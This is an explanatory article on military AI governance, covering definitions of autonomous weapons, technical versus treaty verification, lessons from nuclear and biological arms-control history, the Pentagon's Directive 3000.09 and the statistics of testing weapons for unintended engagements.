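# Military AI governance: how technical verification, treaties and strategic stability affect one another

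## Testing, agreements and strategy in military AI governance

Military AI governance consists of the rules, tests, agreements and institutions that shape how armed forces build, buy and use artificial intelligence. Many military uses of AI are far removed from weapons, such as predicting when an engine will need repair or sorting satellite images. Governments argue mostly about the uses that come close to the decision to kill. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. On that view, a ban on all military AI is about as practical as a late nineteenth-century pledge to fight without industry would have been, though states might still agree to limit particular uses.

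For a limit on military AI to take hold, engineers have to show what a system will do, diplomats have to agree on the limit, and rival powers have to judge themselves safer with it than without it. Any of these can happen without the others.

### The systems in question

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon adopted nearly those words in a directive of November 2012, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. A missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot has chosen falls outside the definition because a person selected the target. Even specialists have trouble with the boundaries. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* criticizes the routine use of "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" as if they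 meant the same thing. Governments meeting in Geneva still dispute the wording because the definition determines which weapons a future rule would cover.

An AI decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions, while a human formally decides. But an officer who spends only a few seconds approving each target on a machine's list may have little real control over the decision. These systems therefore also raise the issue of human control, the requirement that people make, or can effectively direct and stop, decisions to use force. States disagree on what this requirement demands. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the software-linked kill chain, the sequence that runs from finding a target to striking it, should itself count as a weapon system.

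Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. AI could be used in these systems without having any control over launches, for instance to help analysts read data from early-warning sensors.

### Two meanings of "verification"

Engineers and diplomats use the word "verification" differently. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines verification as assessing how well a system meets a specification, and validation as assessing whether it meets the operational need, in the most realistic environment that testers can arrange. A drone can pass verification and fail validation if its specification is wrong. Together with testing and evaluation, these make up TEVV, the military procedures that produce technical assurance. This assurance is evidence, given to a system's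 own builder or user, that the system will do what they intend and nothing else.

In arms control, verification means checking whether another party is complying with its obligations. A United Nations expert panel (2007) described it as collecting, collating and analysing information to make that judgement. *AI Verification*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the same meaning to AI, where verification determines whether countries' AI systems comply with treaty obligations. "Treaty verification" is a less ambiguous term for this.

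A hypothetical case shows how much the two differ. Country A builds a small armed drone, and its software has a setting that makes the drone wait for an operator's approval before each attack. A's testers fly it in rain, darkness and under radio jamming, and it waits every time. It passes every national test, so A's generals have decent grounds for trusting it.

A's rival, country B, has learned almost nothing, because a drone that waits for approval looks exactly like one that doesn't. A could publish its test results, but B couldn't tell whether the drones in the field run the software that was tested. A could let B's inspectors read the code, at the risk of showing them how the drone recognises targets and so how to fool it (the transparency–security trade-off, an old problem in arms control). Even then, A could change the setting as soon as the inspectors left. CNAS treats this as the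 basic weakness of inspecting software, because a state can update a whole fleet far more quickly than it can build missiles or enrichment plants.

Verifying that A complies with the agreement also doesn't establish that the drone is accurate. If B somehow confirmed that the setting was on and would stay on, it would know that A was keeping its promise, but it would still not know whether the drone would hit the right truck once an operator approved a strike.

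To get around this problem, CSET proposes that inspectors examine only "verification zones", the few subsystems that AI must not control, such as the one that releases a weapon, and leave the rest closed. To catch later tampering, inspectors could keep a cryptographic hash of the approved software, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if anyone alters the code. They could also attach a monitor to the drone to record the radiation its electronics give off while the code runs, and look for changes. CSET says these ideas need more research before anyone can call them workable. A would also have to fly weapons fitted with its rival's seals or sensors, which would be hard to accept.

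The other option is a rule that can be checked without inspecting software. States could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run, because such drones are easy to recognise. CNAS cites several Cold War treaties as a precedent. They limited whole classes of missile because a rule covering only nuclear-armed missiles would have been harder to verify. However, a broader rule also bans weapons that nobody objected to.

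Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. AI has no accepted equivalent. Tools for interpreting the inner workings of a neural network exist, but they don't yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive.

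### Kinds of agreement

A treaty is legally binding, while a political declaration is a public commitment without legal force. A confidence-building measure is a usually voluntary step, such as a notification or a hotline, that makes rivals less likely to misread each other but does not limit their forces. For example, country A might warn country B before flying drones near their border. A would keep all its drones, and B would have less reason to be alarmed. The United Nations panel cites the Vienna Document, under which European and North American states exchange information about their armed forces, as a confidence-building measure that has helped.

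States discuss military AI in several forums. They discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. The UN General Assembly discusses both autonomous weapons and military AI more broadly, and decides by vote. The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, begun by the Netherlands and South Korea, produce voluntary principles.

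CNAS found that an agreement's legal status has historically had little or no bearing on whether states keep it, so there is little reason to expect treaties to work best. States broke binding rules when they used gas in the First World War and bombed undefended cities in the Second, while members of the Australia Group, an informal arrangement dating from 1985, have kept to its controls on exports that could help to make chemical or biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union held back from neutron bombs without any formal agreement. On this account, armies in wartime show restraint mostly because they fear the enemy will answer in kind, so restraint depends largely on what each side can see of the other.

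### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to race for an advantage in arms (arms-race stability). The term comes from nuclear strategy, and its users have never agreed on one meaning, according to a Carnegie Endowment study (2013). The narrowest definition listed there, from the American arms negotiator Edward Warner, has the same two parts.

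Crisis stability holds when neither side sees a reason to strike first out of fear that the other is about to. CSIS's *Advanced Strategic SA Capabilities and Stability Risks* traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling. Intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Europe strained crisis stability because they could arrive within minutes. A leader who received a warning had little time to check it and some reason to fire before losing the means to do so. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Military preparations can also add to the danger. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, notes that seemingly routine steps to ready forces for a possible war can interfere with the diplomacy meant to prevent it.

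Arms-race stability exists when neither side feels it must build more or better weapons for fear that the other will gain a meaningful advantage. The leading naval powers lacked this stability before 1922, when each was building battleships because the others were. The fear of falling behind was enough to keep the race going, even if no one expected an attack soon. The powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty largely to escape the expense.

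Country A's drone could upset both. Suppose relations worsen and A moves a thousand of the drones to the border. B's commanders don't know whether the drones would attack on their own if their radio links failed. If they assume so, they have a reason to destroy the drones soon, while they are still on the ground. If the crisis passes, B may spend the next five years buying drones that don't wait for approval, guessing that A's never did. A's excellent test results don't reassure B, and may make things worse, because a reliable drone is more dangerous to face.

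### From a risk to a change in practice

For governance to alter what soldiers do, five things have to happen, roughly in order. Different people control each of them.

Developers and military testers are best placed to identify risks. In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees testing under realistic conditions, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. But the department's guidebook on autonomous systems warns that requirements are often vague or untestable, and that components whose inner workings nobody can inspect will behave in unknown ways in untested situations. The guidebook also leaves out decision aids that don't physically act, so a program that recommends targets to an officer has to be tested under other guidance. As a result, a risk can go unnoticed because it falls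 between two offices.

Next, defence ministries have to turn the risk into a measurable rule at home, and diplomats with technical advisers have to do the same abroad. The United Nations panel recommended that states, where circumstances allow, define their commitments so that others can verify them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* says more exactly, for large AI systems, that inspectors can check a rule if its drafters can state it in measurable properties of the models, data and code. "No gas" meets this kind of test for shells, but "no AI" fails it because people can't agree on what counts as AI. "Human control" is hard to measure for a similar reason. Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is far easier to measure, which is one reason researchers favour monitoring it. But small-scale AI may be enough for a narrow military job, so a limit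 on giant training runs could miss a dangerous system such as country A's drone.

Then states have to accept the rule. Governments negotiate it and, if it is a treaty, national ratification procedures decide whether it binds them. CNAS separates whether a limit is desirable from whether it is feasible, and finds that desirability depends most on the weapon's military value, because states rarely give up something that wins battles, however horrible it is. New technology makes this harder to judge, because no one yet knows what they would be giving up. At the CCW, a single determined state can block a decision. The General Assembly can outvote objectors but can't bind them. In December 2025 it adopted a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia among the five, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and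 Boulanin, 2026). The resolution set up only three days of informal talks. A majority that lacks the leading military powers can shape opinion, but it doesn't restrain the forces people worry about most.

States then need a way to check compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical plants, but military AI has no such inspectorate. Even where inspectors exist, the United Nations panel leaves the final judgement on compliance to the states that signed. Formal inspection isn't always necessary. The Washington Naval Treaty had no provision for it, perhaps because a battleship under construction is hard to hide. Where rivals can neither inspect nor observe, an agreement is what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* calls "trust-backed", and states tend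 to want limits on a rival most when they trust it least. A promise to keep AI out of some part of NC3 would be trust-backed, since an adversary probably couldn't see whether anyone had kept it.

Last, procurement, training and doctrine have to change, which is up to defence ministries, the armed services and the legislatures that fund them. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that armed forces gain advantages from technology more often by working it into training, doctrine and routine than by inventing it. If so, limits on military AI have to be built into them too, or they will have no practical effect. The centre is somewhat reassured that armed forces absorb new tools slowly, because an agreement reached now would still have years to shape practice.

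The Pentagon is trying to shorten that interval. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth corrected and reissued guidance meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding weapons against drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo then set near-term deadlines for the new command, two months after Hegseth had proposed it. Neither step needed a treaty or a rival's consent, so a ministry can change practice while diplomats are still defining terms. By the time they finish, units may already be trained to use the weapon and officials may be ready to defend its budget.

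An effort can stall at any of these points, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the next. Four questions help to find where a given case stalled. What technical knowledge did anyone have of how the system behaves? What did the parties agree, and in what form? What did each power want, including what it wanted to keep for itself? And what changed in what armed forces bought, how they trained, and what their officers could do?

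## Why verification worked for some nuclear treaties and not for biological weapons

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests but couldn't agree on how many times a year inspectors could visit Soviet territory to look for secret tests. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would allow two or three visits. The United States had once asked for 20 and by February wanted seven, according to a chronology in TIME. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. They never agreed on a number, and that summer they settled for a treaty that left out underground tests.

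In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors watch the gates of a missile plant day and night. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons entirely but still has no standing inspection system. Better monitoring instruments explain only part of this difference.

### Three inspections or seven

Tests in the air or the sea are fairly easy to detect because they produce sound waves, radio waves or radioactive debris. A bomb buried deep enough to trap its debris leaves only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the only method experts accepted at the time for telling the two apart. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, it should first move down at some stations.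 If the signal is weak, background noise hides this first movement and the event stays ambiguous. In an oral history published by ADST (2016), which interviews former diplomats, an American participant recalled that Washington would accept no plan without visits to the sites of suspicious signals.

Nobody knew how many ambiguous events there would be. In 1958, Soviet experts expected about 20 a year worldwide that were as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, and American experts expected 100. A few months later, the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress the figure was probably 700 to 3,000, with 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew the number for those two countries was about zero.

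Part of the error came from how the Americans converted seismic magnitude into explosive yield. They used a formula from their own tests in Nevada, m = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y, where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. By this formula, a magnitude of 4.75 means a yield of about 19 kilotons. Later data from the main Soviet test site gave m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, by which the same magnitude means only about 2.5 kilotons. The rock there transmitted the energy of an explosion much better than the rock in Nevada, so a secret test at that site would have been harder to hide than the Americans feared.

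Even an exact count of ambiguous seismic events would not have settled how many inspections were enough. Suppose instruments record 70 such events in a year, and one of them is a hidden test. If inspectors choose events at random, three visits give them a 3 in 70 chance of examining the test, or about 4%, and seven visits give them 10%. A 10% chance would deter a government that weighs only the average outcome if the harm from getting caught were more than nine times the benefit of a secret test. With three visits, the harm would have to be more than 22 times the benefit. Seismic data could not show how much Moscow valued another test or how much it would have minded exposure.

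Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events. They could discard any that started deeper than a drill can reach, and any aftershocks of a known earthquake. If that left 20 of the 70 events, inspectors would have a 15% chance of examining the hidden test with three visits and a 35% chance with seven. Repeated cheating would also raise the odds. If five of the 70 events were hidden tests, inspectors choosing at random would have about a 20% chance of examining at least one with three visits, and 42% with seven.

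But inspectors can misread the evidence. In December 1961, the United States set off a three-kiloton device 350 metres under New Mexico, and seismologists calculated that it was about 130 kilometres down. Rules proposed by the Soviet Union would have required inspectors to treat it as an earthquake.

By August 1962, the Pentagon's seismic research programme predicted only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union at magnitude 4.75 or above. Seven visits a year could have covered about half of them or more, and three could have covered 20% to 30%. The Americans still worried about smaller explosions. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1963 that the US government believed the Soviets could conceal underground tests below five kilotons.

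The two sides also disagreed about the purpose of inspection. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Americans thought promises to disarm were empty without controls, while the Soviets thought controls without disarmament were espionage. A misunderstanding about the number of inspections made things worse. The U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that Soviet officials believed, after two conversations with the American negotiator Arthur Dean, that he would accept two to four. Dean, who had spoken without an interpreter, insisted he had said eight to ten. Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate, and Richards and Zavales doubt he could have won that many votes for a comprehensive ban, even with a number of inspections the Soviets accepted.

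In July, Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow inspections. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that he compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room but not the bacon. Excluding underground tests removed the need for inspectors, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Each side expected to detect the remaining kinds of test with its own equipment, and the treaty doesn't mention verification.

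The treaty reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons development. Kennedy had won the support of his military chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground testing. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

### Telling one missile from another

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty raised a narrower question, which inspectors could answer with a simple instrument. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, whose range exceeded the treaty's limit. Both missiles travelled in sealed canisters on mobile launchers, and the Soviets planned to base SS-25s at former SS-20 sites. American negotiators feared that some canisters there would still hold SS-20s.

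The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were similar, but not externally identical as Fujimoto and Benz say. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, their first stages were alike, but the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The closed canister hid that difference but not the neutrons from the nuclear warheads, and the SS-20 carried three warheads while the SS-25 carried one.

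The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited one base with SS-20s and one with SS-25s and measured the neutrons coming from each type, while Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. On later visits, inspectors measured each canister from the outside and passed the missile if the result was within 50% of the benchmark set by those first readings. Otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister. Even when every missile passed, the inspectors could pick one canister at random and have it opened. The margin was generous, presumably because three warheads give a very different reading from one.

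The inspectors learned whether a canister held one warhead or three, but little else about a missile the Soviets were allowed to keep. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a Sandia National Laboratories conference paper, notes that no other verification provision in the treaty dealt with the nuclear components.

Inspectors at Votkinsk, the closed city where the Soviets assembled SS-25s, worked under similar limits. Up to 30 Americans could live there and watch the plant's gates, but not enter it. They weighed and measured railcars large enough to hold an SS-20, used imaging equipment to check the size of the missile inside, and could have eight canisters opened each year. Soviet inspectors had matching rights at a former rocket-motor plant in Utah.

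### Enough access, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a general explanation of when such arrangements are possible. In their model, one state could secretly build a weapon and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. Leaving out a factor that discounts future gains, the state that could arm will keep its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the total benefit of the deal, which is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the state would gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying to build it. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

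With invented values of S = 10, G = 40, k = 1 and λ = 0.2, the temptation is 7 and the penalty is 2 + 8τ, so monitors need at least a 63% chance of catching a secret effort. Suppose inspectors could reach 63% only by touring missile bases, but at 50% would already have learned enough to make an attack on those bases attractive. Then no level of access would both show compliance and be safe, and the two states would make no deal even though both would benefit from one.

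The model also implies that some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying. The neutron detector came close to revealing only that.

The INF talks fit the theory well. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, but American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept these at their own sites. In the second round, they proposed access to a single production plant, with sensors that would reveal a banned missile without exposing the design of a permitted one. Soviet political leaders also changed their minds, deciding that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military strength. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), which introduces a later book by Vaynman, describes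 her argument that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leaders, can make agreements between enemies possible.

Iraq, one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept blocking inspectors from presidential palaces and from the offices of the agency that guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between transparency and security. That is a strong claim, since the war had several causes, but the case does show that a state with nothing illegal to hide may still refuse inspectors.

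### Beer, vaccines or weapons

A neutron detector can identify an SS-20 missile because its three warheads produce a physical signal that one warhead doesn't. Biological weapons rarely give inspectors such a clear signal. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, as Daley notes, and the plant may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. To find out what the fermenter was for, inspectors might have to study the company's records, samples and methods, which could expose those secrets.

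Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, trace this problem to two properties of a technology. One is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. The other is how widely armed forces and industry use it, because someone inspecting a widely used technology will also learn about many other things. They examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and found roughly the following pattern.

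| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: states agreed limits and had several ways to check them | Warships: states agreed limits and relied on their own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear materials: states agreed limits and accepted intrusive inspections | Biotechnology, drones, cyber weapons: states agreed almost no limits |

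Civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart in both nuclear energy and biotechnology. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and satellite images can't show which it is doing. States let inspectors into such plants partly because a visit reveals little about the rest of their armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that the inspectors could show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. Biotechnology has spread through so many industries that it is harder for states to agree to similar inspections.

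This explanation doesn't fit chemical weapons well, because chemical plants are also widespread, yet the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. They work under rules that industry pressed for to protect its trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe treat chemical weapons as a niche technology because armed forces have few uses for them, but that is largely true of biological weapons too. The properties of the technology made a biological inspection system harder to agree on but did not rule one out.

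Negotiators tried to add a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, but major powers blocked it in 2001, according to *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). Daley mentions disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive biological research and export controls. The number of parties may matter as well. In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) gave each of 31 agreements a score out of 100 for the strength of its verification. The INF Treaty scored 53.74 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. They found that treaties among many states tend to have weaker verification than treaties between two, even for equally dangerous weapons. Two rivals with similar arsenals can each demand from the other what they are willing to grant, but a vaccine producer and a country with no biotechnology industry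 lack that symmetry. The scores depend on weights that Miars and colleagues chose, so the size of the gap between the two treaties means less than its direction.

### Who decides what is adequate

Nancy Gallagher, who wrote the doctoral dissertation *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), emphasises politics more. As Daley summarises her work, instruments have measurable limits and error rates, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. Opponents of an agreement can then use a real technical doubt to keep raising the standard of verification they demand.

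During the test-ban talks, it was unclear whether a country could hide an underground test. In 1959, the American physicist Albert Latter calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. A US government panel thought a tenfold reduction more realistic. Hans Bethe, the physicist who presented the theory to the Soviets with Latter, said they seemed stunned that Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. The physics was sound, but building a cavity was difficult. In 1962 the United States set out to build one for a test of just 100 tons, at a planned cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction, even though it wasn't trying to keep the work secret. Supporters of the ban could conclude that nobody would attempt this on a useful scale, but opponents could still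 reply that nobody had proved it impossible.

Coe and Vaynman accept that domestic politics gets in the way of deals, but they argue that hawks can block one only because the fear of exposure keeps inspections too weak to satisfy them. If so, better monitoring from a distance should win the hawks over.

Seismology offers a rough test. Richards and Zavales show that by the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard Washington had demanded in 1963, without the global network experts had proposed in 1958. Yet states completed a comprehensive test ban only in 1996, and it has never entered into force. This supports Gallagher's argument, but not decisively, because Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that both states would prefer to avoid the cost of arming, and governments that wanted new warheads had reasons to keep testing however good the seismographs were.

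Joint technical work can at least leave opponents with fewer doubts to raise. Scientists did little of it in the early talks, and each side rejected the other's data. The Soviets dismissed American measurements because the seismographs weren't the model both sides had agreed on. When the Soviets reported that 660 tons of conventional explosive had shaken the ground as much as a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada, Latter refused to believe it without more details. Later knowledge suggests the Soviet report was about right.

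The Group of Scientific Experts, which met in Geneva, took a slower approach. According to Daley, it spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later built into the verification system of the 1996 treaty. That system's main seismic network can detect and locate events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. In 1960, diplomats discussed a threshold of 4.75, which corresponds to a signal about 30 times stronger.

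The group's work shows that rivals can solve technical problems together before their governments are ready to agree. This approach appeals to those who want to prepare for checking limits on AI chips, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends. But the group had plenty of time and could rely on existing arms-control institutions. Even so, a working monitoring system has not been enough to bring the test ban into force.

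### The end of New START

New START limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia from 2011. Miars and colleagues gave it 56.84 out of 100, the second-highest score they report, after its 1991 predecessor. Inspectors could read a unique identifier on each missile and bomber, under an annex that the Nuclear Threat Initiative has published. They also carried neutron detectors, building on the method used under the INF Treaty. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) describes how American inspectors in Russia used a new detector model to confirm that objects were not nuclear.

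The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency measures in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Both happened even though the detectors still worked and missiles were no harder to tell from civilian rockets than before.

Vaynman and Volpe's two properties therefore can't explain the timing, although they claim only that technology makes agreements easier or harder, other things being equal. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off explains it better. Inspectors who learn the layout of a missile base are more dangerous when their government is arming a country that is fighting yours. Access that was safe in 2011 could have become unsafe by 2023 even if the equipment hadn't changed. But the trade-off explains the suspension better than it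 explains the failure to negotiate a replacement.

Gallagher's emphasis on politics fits the whole episode only loosely, because her argument concerns how much uncertainty governments will accept, and uncertainty about Russian missiles was not the main obstacle. An older argument from the Carnegie Endowment (2010) fits better: verification matters less than relations between the powers and their ability to enforce a ban, because even with perfect detection they must still decide what to do about a violation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper hostile to arms control, similarly accuses Washington of usually avoiding serious action over violations to keep negotiations going.

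American interests had also shifted. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that the United States now has to deter two nuclear peers, and that limits on its weapons won't solve that problem. A treaty with Russia alone does not restrain China, however well inspectors can count Russian warheads. Since New START ended, the United States and Russia have had no formal system for monitoring each other's long-range nuclear forces, and each has to rely on its own satellites and intelligence.

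## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and its 2026 rewrite

No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons. The main US rule on them is an internal Pentagon order, Directive 3000.09, which the department's leaders can rewrite without asking Congress or another government. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. It is meant to reduce "unintended engagements", in which a weapon attacks people or objects that its commanders did not mean to hit.

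The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It created a working group to help senior officials review new weapons, and it requires any AI in a weapon to follow the ethical principles the department adopted in 2020. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, called it "not a major policy change", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported, and said the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

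### What the directive requires

The directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. It is often mistaken for a ban on such weapons, or for a rule that a human must be "in the loop", approving each attack, but it contains neither. Even Pentagon officials misdescribe it. In June 2026, one said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

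The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define this phrase. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. People can also exercise this judgement well before an attack. An officer might, for example, send a drone to search ten square kilometres of empty desert for an hour and destroy any enemy tanks it finds. Nobody approves the individual targets, but the officer chose the place, the time and the weapon. That may be enough in empty desert but might not be over a town, and the directive doesn't settle either case.

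This drone would need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Before development, they check that the design leaves room for human judgement and that the drone will break off or request its operator's input if it can't finish an attack within the intended time and area. Before fielding, they check the test results, the training and the legal review, and confirm that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

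Many weapons don't need this senior review, though they must still satisfy the Pentagon's ordinary buying rules. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt. So is a gun that automatically shoots down missiles approaching a crewed ship, provided that a sailor supervises it and can stop it. The gun would lose this exemption if it could select people as targets. Similar exemptions apply to the defence of bases and of uncrewed vehicles, and to weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

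The boundary of the semi-autonomous category is hard to draw. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm sent after a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may track down and attack each one, or whether that would make them autonomous weapons.

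The exemption also depends on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon, and some weapons can operate more autonomously than their owners allow. Anduril, an American defence company, makes Altius drones that can find and track targets by themselves, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to decide whether to attack. Commanders need approval to switch such a weapon to autonomous use, but only that rule, and perhaps a software setting, prevents them from switching it without approval.

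The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the directive's separate section on testing. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists a provision on notification of these waivers under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Just Security interprets current policy as not authorising fully autonomous offensive weapons, but adds that the department has never directly said it isn't deploying any.

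### What failure-free tests can show

The directive calls for tests that give "sufficient confidence" in a weapon, but it doesn't quantify that confidence. It asks for an acceptable risk of failure in a weapon that still does its job, because a weapon could avoid hitting the wrong target by never firing. The under secretary for research oversees how minimum thresholds are set.

Suppose the threshold for the tank-hunting drone is one unintended engagement in 1,000 attacks. If the drone fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

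(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the drone's true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean trials.

If the drone fails once, testers need about 4,740 trials in total to support the same claim. Even a drone with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 28,000. Three thousand live trials may be affordable for a cheap drone, but hardly for an expensive missile. A rate of 1 in 1,000 is also not very low for a weapon that an army uses in large numbers, because over 1,000 attacks it gives a 63% chance of at least one unintended engagement.

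The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble wartime conditions. If testers flew 2,700 of their 3,000 trials in clear weather and 300 in fog, the upper bound on the failure rate in fog is 1%, ten times the overall figure. If they flew none in snow, they have no bound for snow. The overall failure rate could then be as high as about 5% if 5% of wartime attacks take place in snow, even after 3,000 trials without a failure in other weather.

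Repeating a trial may add little evidence. Suppose testers run 30 scenes 100 times each without a failure, and the software reacts to each scene in nearly the same way every time. The 3,000 clean results then amount to only about 30 independent ones, which leaves an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate.

An enemy makes matters worse by looking for conditions that make the drone fail. Suppose 1 in 10,000 possible paint patterns makes the software mistake an ambulance for a tank. Testers who tried 3,000 patterns at random would have a 74% chance of missing every bad one. An enemy who found one could paint it on every ambulance near the front and make the drone fail almost every time. The directive requires tests against "adaptive adversaries", but testers can only try the tricks they think of.

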